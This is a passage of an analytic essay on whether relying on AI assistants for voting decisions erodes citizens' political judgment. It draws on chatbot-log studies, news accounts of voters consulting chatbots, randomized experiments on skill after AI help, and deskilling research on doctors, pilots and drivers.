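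These shares may not apply to voters in general, because none of the collections is a random sample. WildChat came from a public website that offered OpenAI's models to people who agreed to let researchers collect and publish their conversations. People who accept those terms may be less inclined to discuss their vote. LMSYS-Chat came mainly from a site where visitors compared models in 2023. ShareChat consists of conversations that users made public through a link. Its political share was 18.7 percent, compared with 3.9 percent in LMSYS-Chat. Opinion and argument made up a quarter of ShareChat's political messages, perhaps because people prefer to share conversations in which they have something to say. All three collections also end at least a year before the 2026 midterms.

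The sorting was also imperfect. Human coders checked 3,000 messages and agreed with the model on whether a message was political in 85 percent of cases, but they agreed on the purpose of only 64 percent of the clearly political ones. Zu's example of an information request, a partly redacted message about how rarely France enforces its expulsion orders, reads more like a comment than a question. Even with many such errors, the broad finding that people ask for help far more often than they argue could still be right, but small differences between categories would be unreliable.

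Zu's scheme has no category for requests for a recommendation, which is a bigger gap for the study of delegation. A coder could file "How should I vote on the data center question?" under information, since the user wants to know something, or under opinion, since the answer involves a judgment. Zu also classified only the users' messages. If a person asked for two candidates' records and the assistant added which candidate suited that person better, the coded data would show only a request for information.

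Zu tested how political conversations change when the stakes become plain by comparing WildChat conversations from the days just before and just after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump on November 6. If nothing else changed suddenly at that moment, a jump in the trend should reflect the news of the result. The political share of conversations rose by 3.9 percentage points in the United States and by 1.0 point elsewhere. Among American political conversations, the share in which users took a position rose by 8.5 points, and the share with emotionally charged language rose by 6.4 points. Neither share changed by a statistically detectable amount outside the United States.

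Election talk alone does not account for the jump. Americans also stated more opinions in political conversations about other subjects, by almost exactly the same 8.5 points. The effects also appeared when Zu set the dividing line six hours earlier, when returns were already coming in, so the timing is less precise than the method suggests. Some people evidently argued with an assistant about the result as others do with friends. Because everyone had voted by then, the jump is evidence of how people reacted to the result but not of how they had decided to vote.

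### From a photo of a ballot to a name

A single conversation can move between facts and advice. In July 2026 the New York Times described several voters who had used chatbots in that year's primaries (the article also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *‘Who should I vote for?’*). One of them, Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles, photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude gave no recommendation at first. She then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and help working out her strategic options, and Claude replied with voter guides and a description of each race.

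The race for mayor troubled her most, because she wanted to keep Spencer Pratt, a Republican, from finishing in the top two and advancing to the general election. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a City Council member. Bass and Raman both advanced, eliminating Pratt.

Taylor asked for a recommendation, went back to collecting facts, and got a recommendation once she supplied a goal. She did part of the work herself by setting the goal, and the views of trusted progressive groups are a kind of shortcut that voters used long before chatbots. For the mayor's race, she left Claude to judge how other people were likely to vote, and therefore which candidate had the better chance of keeping Pratt out. The result does not show whether the advice was good, since both alternatives advanced. A survey like Pew's would probably count Taylor as someone who wanted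 suggestions about her choice, while Zu's scheme would probably count her request for links as a search for information.

Other voters got past the same hesitation in the same way. Chris Johnson, a libertarian in Atlanta, asked ChatGPT which candidate for governor was the most libertarian. When it resisted, he told it to go by their voting histories, and it suggested Brad Raffensperger. NPR reported that ChatGPT told Adam Johnson of Morgantown, West Virginia, that it should not tell him how to vote but could compare candidates by criteria he chose. These safeguards make users state what they care about before they get a candidate's name. This requires a little political thinking that some people might otherwise have skipped, though typing a criterion like "most libertarian" takes only a few seconds.

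Adam Johnson talked through his ballot with ChatGPT for hours. He explained that he usually votes Republican but not for candidates aligned with Trump's movement, and he raised immigration because his views on it lean left. When ChatGPT found little on record about one Senate candidate's immigration views, it did not attribute her party's usual positions to her. But a long conversation could reinforce a user's existing leanings as easily as a short one. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, warned in the same report that a chatbot may pick out material that has this effect, "so you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world."

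States United's *AI and Elections* found no factual errors in its early 2026 tests of two platforms, though many answers were incomplete. Just before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

### Value judgments in everyday conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, looked for a more serious form of dependence in Claude conversations on all subjects. Researchers searched for signs that a conversation might distort the user's picture of reality, value judgments or actions. They counted conversations with the potential to do this separately from those with evidence that it had happened.

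Severe potential for distortion most often involved beliefs about reality, at 0.076 percent of conversations, followed by value judgments. Signs that users had actually formed distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs that they had acted in a distorted way appeared in 0.018 percent. The researchers detected no case in which a user's value judgment had demonstrably been distorted.

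Rates this low can still affect many people. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the study estimates that about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort beliefs. Risk also varies widely by subject. Software development makes up about 40 percent of use and carries minimal risk, so the overall rates do not show how common the problem is when people talk about politics.

They also measure something narrower than delegation. A voter who tells an assistant that she cares about water and low taxes, and asks how to vote, has let it weigh one against the other for her, even if the advice fits her values and doesn't distort them. The absence of confirmed cases is also weak evidence, because a conversation can reveal a lasting change only if the user stays or returns to talk about it, and someone who just takes the advice and votes does neither.

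### More thinking or less

These counts don't measure whether people thought less than they would have otherwise. Suppose two Boulder City residents each ask an assistant to summarise the city's explanation of the data center question. One had planned to read the whole document but now reads only the summary. The other would have thrown it away, but the summary makes her curious about water use and she spends the evening reading about it. Both would look the same in a log and give the same answer to a pollster, although the first has practised political judgment less and the second has practised it more.

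The voters in the New York Times report differed in much the same way. Rikki Powers, a Democrat in Baltimore, had spent about 20 hours researching the previous time he voted. With Claude he spent one hour, including time checking some of the links. He clearly put in less effort, though some of the 20 hours may have gone to finding web pages rather than weighing candidates. Robert Siebelink, in California, faced 61 candidates for governor and felt overwhelmed before he began. If he had not asked Claude, he might have read about a few of them or picked a familiar name. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the newspaper that most voters were never going to spend hours in the county clerk's office.

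Users' own impressions can't settle whether assistants make them better informed. Siebelink described "the most informed voting that I have ever done", while Chris Johnson felt "a bit lazy" and was not sure that everything he had read was right. In Pew's February survey, 28 percent of adults said chatbots helped how informed they were, and 5 percent said they hurt. People can judge whether they feel better informed, but it is hard for them to notice a fact the assistant left out, and they can easily mistake a fluent explanation for their own understanding.

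Comparing users' and non-users' scores on a political quiz would not help much either in measuring how assistants affect political knowledge, because the two groups differ from the start. Americans under 50, for example, are almost three times as likely as older Americans to use chatbots for election information, and they have lived through fewer elections.

Zu suggests linking conversations, with users' consent, to surveys and to panels that question the same people repeatedly. That would improve on anonymous logs by showing who asks for what and how their habits change. Researchers would still need to test people's ability to judge candidates themselves. Powers may be as good at it as he was when he spent 20 hours on the candidates, and one way to find out would be to have him assess an unfamiliar race without a chatbot.

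## Experiments on thinking skills after AI help

If Powers assessed an unfamiliar race without a chatbot, the result would show how well he judges candidates now, but not whether using Claude had made him better or worse at it. Researchers need a comparison group to measure that effect. In the standard experiment, they randomly assign people to practise the same task with or without an AI assistant, then test everyone without it.

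Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, defines what such a test measures. Let *K*₀ be what a person can do unaided before using the assistant, and *K*₁ what the same person can do unaided afterwards. The change in ability is

Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀.

Performance with the assistant's help is a separate quantity, which can rise sharply even when Δ*K* is zero or negative. Because the experiments assign the assistant at random, *K*₀ is about the same in both groups on average, and a difference in *K*₁ that is too large to be luck must come from the assistant. A lower *K*₁ in the assisted group does not prove that anyone got worse, because both groups may have improved, with the assisted group improving less. That would be closer to never-skilling than to deskilling.

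Surveys lack this random assignment. In Gerlich's (2025) survey of 666 people, frequent AI users had lower critical-thinking scores, but *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) points out that the survey's design cannot show that AI use was the cause. Studies of brain activity have other weaknesses. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) found lower activity in people writing essays with ChatGPT, but they had few participants, and the lower activity may mean only that the assistant was doing the writing.

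### Fractions and short arguments

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Liu, Christian and colleagues, reports three experiments of the standard kind with a total of 1,222 American adults. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it every solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on getting answers right. The second experiment repeated the first with improvements, and the third used reading questions. The table gives the results on the final, unaided problems.

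| Experiment | Participants analysed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI help | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overstated the effect. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, in order to leave out people who could not do fractions, but people with the assistant could reach three by copying its answers. They excluded 43 of the 163 people without the assistant and only six of the 191 who had it. They therefore compared almost everyone who had the assistant with roughly the better three-quarters of those who did not.

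In the second experiment, the researchers excluded people based on a short test that everyone took before the assistant appeared, and the two groups then lost similar shares of participants. They also gave the group without AI a sidebar of worked examples and removed it before the final problems, so that both groups lost a source of help. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but was still statistically significant, while the difference in how often the groups skipped problems was not significant.

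Most people with the assistant (61 percent) said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, compared with 76 percent for those who had asked for hints or clarification. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the hints may not explain this difference. The 37 people who said they had not used it at all solved 89 percent, compared with 77 percent in the group that never had it. Both of these groups had practised without AI, so the difference between them probably reflects who the people were, or luck. The same could be true of the difference between asking for answers and asking for hints. The groups had done about equally well on the short test beforehand, but it consisted of only three easy problems.

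The reading experiment tested a skill that voters need. Each question presented two short texts on a topic and asked how the second author would respond to the first. After one trial question, participants answered five questions with or without GPT-5 and then three more alone. Two of these three concerned local policy. In one, an analyst's model predicts that turning a traffic lane into a protected bus lane will lengthen most commuters' journeys in the first year. Two economists, citing several years of data from other cities, reply that travel tends to become more reliable once riders, drivers and traffic signals have adjusted. The correct answer is that the economists would want the analyst to check whether the delays last. To find it, a reader has to notice that the two sides are describing different periods and could both be right. The other policy question, about libraries that stop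 charging late fees, worked the same way.

A Boulder City resident would need this skill to compare a forecast of next year's lease income with a warning about water ten years from now. But the questions covered only part of the resident's task, because nobody had to decide whether the bus lane was worth having.

People who had practised with the assistant got 76 percent of the three questions right, and the others got 89 percent, a difference of about 0.4 of a question per person. Much of this gap seems to come from people not trying. Liu and colleagues counted a question as skipped if someone answered it in under five seconds, too fast to have read the texts. If nearly all the skipped questions were answered wrong, they account for about half of the 13-point gap.

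The result looks more like a loss of effort than a loss of skill, because adults don't lose their reading skills in 15 minutes and five practice questions can't have taught the other group very much. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working alone feel harder. Annoyance at losing the assistant might have the same effect. The other group also lost a sidebar, but it held only general reading tips, which few people would miss. Because the test followed within minutes, it can't show whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

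The sample was small, and a single trial question is a crude check that the groups were equally good readers. When the researchers removed the two weakest scorers from the assisted group to make the groups the same size, the gap narrowed only slightly, with the assisted group at 78 percent and the other at 89 percent. Participants were paid the same however they scored, which may make the experiment more like voting, since Downs's voter also gains almost nothing from getting the answer right. Flat pay would normally be another weakness, because people try harder when something depends on the result.

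### What people do with the help

Students whose grades are at stake have more reason to try. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the students practised, and then they took a closed-book exam with very similar problems. The classes differed only in what students used during practice. Some used their books and notes, some also had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and some had a version called GPT Tutor. Teachers wrote out the correct solutions and common mistakes for GPT Tutor, and the researchers instructed it to give hints but never the full answer.

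Students with the plain chatbot scored 48 percent higher in practice than the classes without AI, but 17 percent lower in the exam. The exam loss was about 5 points from an average of 32, on a scale of 0 to 100. With GPT Tutor, practice scores rose by 127 percent, while exam scores were almost the same as in the classes without AI.

When asked for an answer, the plain chatbot got it right only about half the time. Bastani and colleagues reasoned that students who had studied its faulty solutions would do especially badly on the matching exam problems, but they found no sign of this. This suggests that many students had copied the answers without trying to follow them. Students who used the plain chatbot also did not realize they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

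*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found a similar illusion. After a round without AI, people who had earlier had AI help rated their own success higher than the comparison group did, although they had not reliably done better. Among 97 participants, those who scored higher with the assistant tended to score lower without it. Voters who feel well informed after a long session with an assistant may be overestimating themselves in the same way.

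The students in Turkey did not choose their chatbot, so the difference between the two versions is better evidence than Liu and colleagues' comparison of people who wanted answers with people who wanted hints. But GPT Tutor differed from the plain chatbot in two ways: it gave hints, and it had the correct solutions. In the trials Fan reviewed, researchers randomised access to AI or the tool's design, but never how much of the thinking people did themselves.

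Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to influence this indirectly by deducting points for help. Their 124 participants solved puzzles by putting six objects in order using five logical clues. They worked alone at first, then for 20 minutes with or without a simulated assistant, then alone again. Each request for help revealed one object's correct place and reduced the point earned for solving the puzzle by a small amount. The researchers assigned the size of the deduction at random.

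People asked for help about twice as often when it was cheap, and they improved less than people who had no assistant, but both differences were significant only under a lenient statistical test. In the final round, all groups were equally accurate, but those who had been offered cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had worked without AI. Nearly everyone improved over the session, so cheap help at most slowed learning.

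Wu and colleagues also looked at how long participants worked on a puzzle before asking for help. Each additional minute of independent work, out of 20, was associated with roughly 1.5 percent higher accuracy and 2.5 percent faster answers in the final round. The number of requests was unrelated to improvement once the researchers accounted for starting ability. People who enjoy puzzles may both wait longer to ask for help and learn more, so the link may not be causal. If it is, a voter who works out a tentative view before opening an assistant would keep more of the benefit of practice than one who asks first, even if both ask the same number of questions.

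Programmers who use AI-written code have to know enough to notice when it is wrong, much as voters do with AI-written advice. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using a code library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster than those without one. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the group without AI averaged 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The group without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which was probably useful practice.

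Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and identified six ways participants used the assistant. The two people who let it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86 percent on the quiz, while the four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their work averaged 24 percent. These groups are far too small to show which approach is best.

Even the main comparison had a small sample for this kind of research. Researchers often express an effect as *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. By a common rule of thumb, a study needs about 16/*d*² people in each group to detect an effect reliably. Shen and Tamkin had 26 per group, enough for a *d* of about 0.8, and they found 0.74. In Liu and colleagues' improved fractions experiment, *d* was only 0.2, which would require about 400 people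 per group. Small studies tend to reach statistical significance only when they happen to find a large effect, so their estimates are often too high.

These experiments also depend on participants following the rules. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and stricter instructions reduced the figure only to about 25 percent. The researchers then moved to a platform that let them record participants' screens. Liu and colleagues only asked people not to use other tools, so some participants may have had help when they were supposed to be working unaided.

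### Chatbots compared with web search

Without AI, few voters would work through a ballot question unaided and many would search the web, so search is often a fairer comparison than no help. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), Melumad and Yun reported seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People learned about a topic from a chatbot's summary or from web links, then wrote advice on it for a friend, as described in Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*. Those who used the chatbot came away with shallower knowledge.

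The result held even when both groups received the same facts, so missing information can't fully explain it. Melumad and Yun argue that it occurs because people who search have to find and combine sources themselves, while people who read a summary don't. Their measures of depth included participants' reports of their own learning, which are weak evidence. The ratings by outsiders are more convincing. According to infoDOCKET (2025), 1,501 people who did not know how the writers had done their research found the advice written after chatbot use less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy.

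These findings are consistent with the British trials in which chatbots raised political knowledge about as much as search did, because a voter can know as many facts as her neighbor and still have done less to connect them. But the participants writing advice had little reason to care about its quality because their pay did not depend on it, as PsyPost notes. A resident deciding on a data center near her home might ask more follow-up questions than they did.

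Outside an experiment, people might use both chatbots and search. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) studied people's browsing and found that those who took up chatbots visited a wider range of websites and increasingly combined chatbots with search. An experiment that allows only one tool may therefore overstate what people lose in practice, although people who visit more sites do not necessarily read them more carefully.

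### Experiments that found no harm

Contractor and Reyes found a benefit from AI access in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). One study session without AI raised students' test scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI increased that gain by roughly a quarter. All students took the test without AI, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. Students given AI were somewhat more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated their scores. As Fan reports, the gains came mostly from students who asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their advantage once they no longer had access. These students, too, chose their own approach.

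*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also found no sign that using AI hurt participants' later performance, and less-educated participants did modestly better. However, the follow-up questions were about the problem participants had just worked on, so they tested understanding of that problem more than the ability to handle a new one.

*The calculator analogy* cites four meta-analyses from 2025, which pool results from many studies in the wider literature, and all four found generally positive effects on learning. But such averages can hide large differences between studies. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combined 12 trials in which AI learning aids raised students' knowledge by about half a standard deviation on average. The plausible range for a new trial ran from a loss of 0.81 standard deviations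 to a gain of 1.88, and the reviewers rated the evidence as very uncertain.

The studies may disagree partly because people used the AI for different purposes. A learning aid supports people who want to master a subject, and many of the students in Contractor and Reyes's trial evidently used a general assistant that way. Most voters want to finish the ballot, so they are more like the students in Turkey who asked the plain chatbot for the answer, although voters are not tested afterward.

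### What carries over to politics

Some questions a voter faces have right answers, such as what a yes vote would permit or whether two forecasts really conflict. The reading experiment is relevant to these questions, though it had only one small sample. None of these experiments tested anything like weighing lease income against open desert, which has no right answer.

Practice may also teach people less when there is no answer key. Liu and colleagues showed participants the solution whenever they got a fraction wrong, and Wu and colleagues revealed the correct order after every puzzle. People learn quickly under those conditions. Voters rarely find out whether they judged well, so a citizen who weighs every ballot question alone may improve much more slowly than a student doing fractions. If so, she would also lose less by letting an assistant weigh the questions for her. This argument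 does not apply to effort, which fell in the reading experiment even though there was little to learn.

The short length of the experiments is a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues' sessions took about 15 minutes, while a voter may use an assistant for years. The longest records come from schoolwork. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) followed an online maths platform for eleven quarters after the release of ChatGPT. By Fan's summary, students spent less time on problems that a chatbot could solve, and their scores on supervised memory tests fell while their unsupervised scores rose. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After the students took up AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell.

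Neither study assigned AI at random, but both suggest that the harm seen in short experiments can persist when people use AI week after week. Students do exercises almost daily, but a person who asks an assistant about politics only before elections has far fewer chances to form a habit, unless they form it by using the assistant for other tasks.

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged over a month whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, including some about elections and protests. In each session they rated some items, discussed them with a chatbot that offered evidence and tried to correct their mistakes, and then rated new items alone. Accuracy rose by 21 percent with the chatbot, but accuracy on the new items was 15.3 percent lower in the fourth week than at the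 start.

Rani and colleagues conclude that AI help may damage people's ability to spot false news in the long term, but another of their results makes this doubtful. Participants' scores at the start of each session, before any help, did not change significantly over the month, and a lasting loss of skill should have lowered those scores too. The drop in accuracy straight after using the chatbot may instead be a temporary fall in effort, as in the reading experiment. The study also had no comparison group without the chatbot, so accuracy might have fallen anyway as people tired of the study.

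### A political version of the experiment

Researchers could recruit voters two months before an election and randomly assign them to three groups. Each week, everyone would work through a real ballot measure from another state. The first group could use any source except AI. The second could also ask an AI assistant to explain the measure and set out both sides, and the third could ask it for a recommendation as well. Before the first week and again after the last, everyone would work alone on a test about an unfamiliar measure. The tests could cover each part of citizen competence separately.

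| Part of citizen competence | What participants do without an assistant |
|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | Read the official text and explain what a yes vote would permit |
| Where candidates stand | Use voting records to place candidates on the issue |
| Reasoning about trade-offs | State how much they want of several goals that no option can fully meet |
| Knowing when to doubt | Accept or reject a mixture of true and false claims about the measure |
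| Willingness to make an effort | Read as much or as little as they like while researchers record the time and the sources opened |

Lupia's idea of a competent vote suggests a way to assess the vote even though it has no correct answer. Participants would vote on the practice measure, read a thorough briefing with arguments from both campaigns, and vote again. Anyone who switched would have first cast a vote that she would not have cast with fuller information. A briefing can also sway people by being well written, but all three groups would read the same one. If people who had relied on recommendations switched more often than the others, they had probably been making less competent choices on their own.

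Researchers could distinguish a lasting loss of skill from a brief drop in effort by giving a second, unannounced test a month or two after the election. They would also have to pay every participant the same amount, because a bonus for accuracy would give participants a reason to try that voters do not have. If the effects were as small as in the improved fractions experiment, each group would need about 400 people at the final test, and more at the start to allow for dropouts.

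## Studies of skilled workers after automation

Pilots, doctors and drivers have relied on machines for years, and researchers have tested some of them with the machines switched off. Such tests can show effects of long-term reliance that a two-month trial would not.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why operators' skills matter even when the machine usually works well. Engineers automate an industrial process but keep a human operator to take over when something goes wrong. The operator then has little to do for long stretches and loses the practice that taking over requires. The first people to supervise automated plants had learned by running them by hand, and Bainbridge worried that their successors would not have that experience.

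A voter with an assistant is in a similar position. Suppose an assistant wrongly tells a Boulder City resident that a no vote will stop Townsite Solar 2, the disputed project outside the tract. To catch the mistake, she has to suspect that the measure covers only certain land and then check the official text. People learn to do this by reading ballot measures, which she now leaves to the assistant. And because a wrong answer can read just like a right one, nothing warns her when to step in.

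### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. It was active only on some days, so the doctors still did many colonoscopies without it.

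The researchers compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

The fall in detection may have had other causes. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex but could not adjust for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was missing for 37 percent of patients. Detection also fell most at the two centres where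 it had been highest, as it would if their autumn rates had been high by chance. To rule out these explanations, the researchers would have needed similar centres without AI for comparison over the same period.

With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of colonoscopies, no better than before they had AI, even though AI had raised detection by an average of 8 percentage points in 20 earlier randomised trials. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered detection with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the doctors' own searching had got worse and AI made up only part of the loss. If so, the earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefit, because the doctors in them had also grown used to AI and did worse than usual without it.

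Later studies have not found the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped, a difference that could easily be chance. But the margin of error includes a fall of about five percentage points, so the study doesn't rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one.

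Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. The decline in Poland may therefore have been a temporary habit of waiting for the software's marks, much like the brief drop in effort in the reading experiment. A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Detection in the other rooms did not decline over that period, although the experience doctors gained in those years could have hidden a loss.

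Even a real decline in skill might be harmless. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors who trust the software to spot growths may focus on other work, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. A voter who stops looking up facts could likewise spend the time weighing them, but she may not. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied in the same issue that they had meant their study only to generate hypotheses.

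### What airline pilots kept and lost

Studies of pilots give a better idea of which skills fade. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they were significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

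Modern airline pilots fly constantly but leave much of the work to computers. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation turned off. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. Their hand-flying was mostly sound, although only two said they ever practised with all the main flying aids off.

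The 16 pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer, a skill none of them practised. Nearly all could still operate the older radio equipment, but seven misplaced the point at which a pilot must abandon a landing if the runway is not in sight, three descended below the minimum permitted altitude, and only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots still knew how to use the equipment but had failed to keep checking the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

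The researchers also secretly disabled the warning system and introduced false instrument readings. The pilots almost always remarked that something was wrong, but when an altimeter was faulty, 12 of the 16 followed it until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. All five pilots who never compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit were among those 12. A voter can make the same mistake if an AI assistant's answer strikes her as odd but she does not check another source.

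Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they inferred the decay from the pilots' strong early training. Some pilots may never have been good at finding faults. The 1971 study avoids this weakness because its pilots had shown they were proficient, but it did not involve automation. In both studies, thinking skills suffered more than manual ones. Political judgment consists entirely of thinking skills, so voters can take little reassurance from the pilots' sound hand-flying.

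Pilots may be able to limit the loss of skill by following what the automation does. In one experiment, an experimenter asked pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in errors. Habitually checking the computer's work may help pilots keep their skills, or some people may simply be more attentive.

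### Drivers who follow directions

Using satellite navigation is closer to everyday use of an AI assistant, because most drivers are amateurs and are not required to practise. Dahmani and Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers in virtual environments for *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020). Those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. Three years later, the researchers retested 13 of the drivers, and those who had used GPS most in the meantime showed a greater decline in spatial memory.

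Following the same people over time is better than surveying them once, but 13 people is a very small sample. In a group that small, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so the estimate may well be too high. It is also uncertain whether GPS use caused the decline. *How is GPS used?* reviews studies in which people who depended more on GPS reported a poorer sense of direction and more anxiety about finding their way. These people may use GPS because they navigate badly, and their skills might have declined faster even without it.

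### Wrong advice and missing warnings

People can also miss a machine's mistake even when they have the skill to catch it. In automation bias, they either accept wrong advice or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured the first form by having 27 radiologists rate 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each X-ray came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026) reports the results in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis.

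| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the advice was right, the three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well. Experience helped only when the advice was wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. Voters with a reliable assistant might likewise seem equally competent until it made a mistake. The effect would probably be smaller in a hospital, since the experiment had an unusually high error rate and no patient depended on the answers.

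In a separate experiment, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI failed to flag, the typical reader's detection rate fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers also spent less time looking at the relevant areas. Voters could similarly miss drawbacks of a ballot measure that an assistant leaves off its list, because a voter who assumes the list is complete has no particular reason to look for more.

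Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Voters who follow a newspaper or a union also risk being misled. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) notes that people defer more when advice is harder to check, which is a particular concern for voting recommendations.

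### How far the comparison with voters holds

Professionals have more skill to lose than voters do. A 50-year-old American who has voted in every even-year November general election since turning 18 has voted about 16 times, while each of the Polish doctors had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. Professionals also get more feedback. A laboratory can tell an endoscopist whether the growth she removed was an adenoma, and a pilot who flies too slowly sets off a warning. An endoscopist may never learn about the adenomas she missed, but most voters get even less feedback on their choices.

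These differences make deskilling less of a concern for many citizens. If pilots' thinking skills faded within four months, people who consider politics only at elections must be out of practice every time, with or without an assistant. The minority who read and argue about politics every week are more like the professionals, because they use their skill often and could lose it if they began asking an assistant for conclusions instead. Employers and regulators can also require professionals to practice, which no one can require of voters. Pilots are not allowed to fly on instruments after six months without practice, and van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule regular work with the AI off.

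A lost skill may also stop being necessary. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports that the surgeon Nabil Chehade once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. He said that within 15 or 20 years, the technology had improved so much that they could deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. Assistants may likewise become so accurate that voters rarely need to check a fact. But surgeons can see whether patients recover and hospitals can compare results, while voters have no similar way to tell whether an assistant weighed their values properly.

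### People who start with an assistant

The term "never-skilling" fits young citizens better than "deskilling" because many of them will have had an AI assistant before they first vote. The Dutch and American surveys also found that young people are more inclined than older people to use one for politics.

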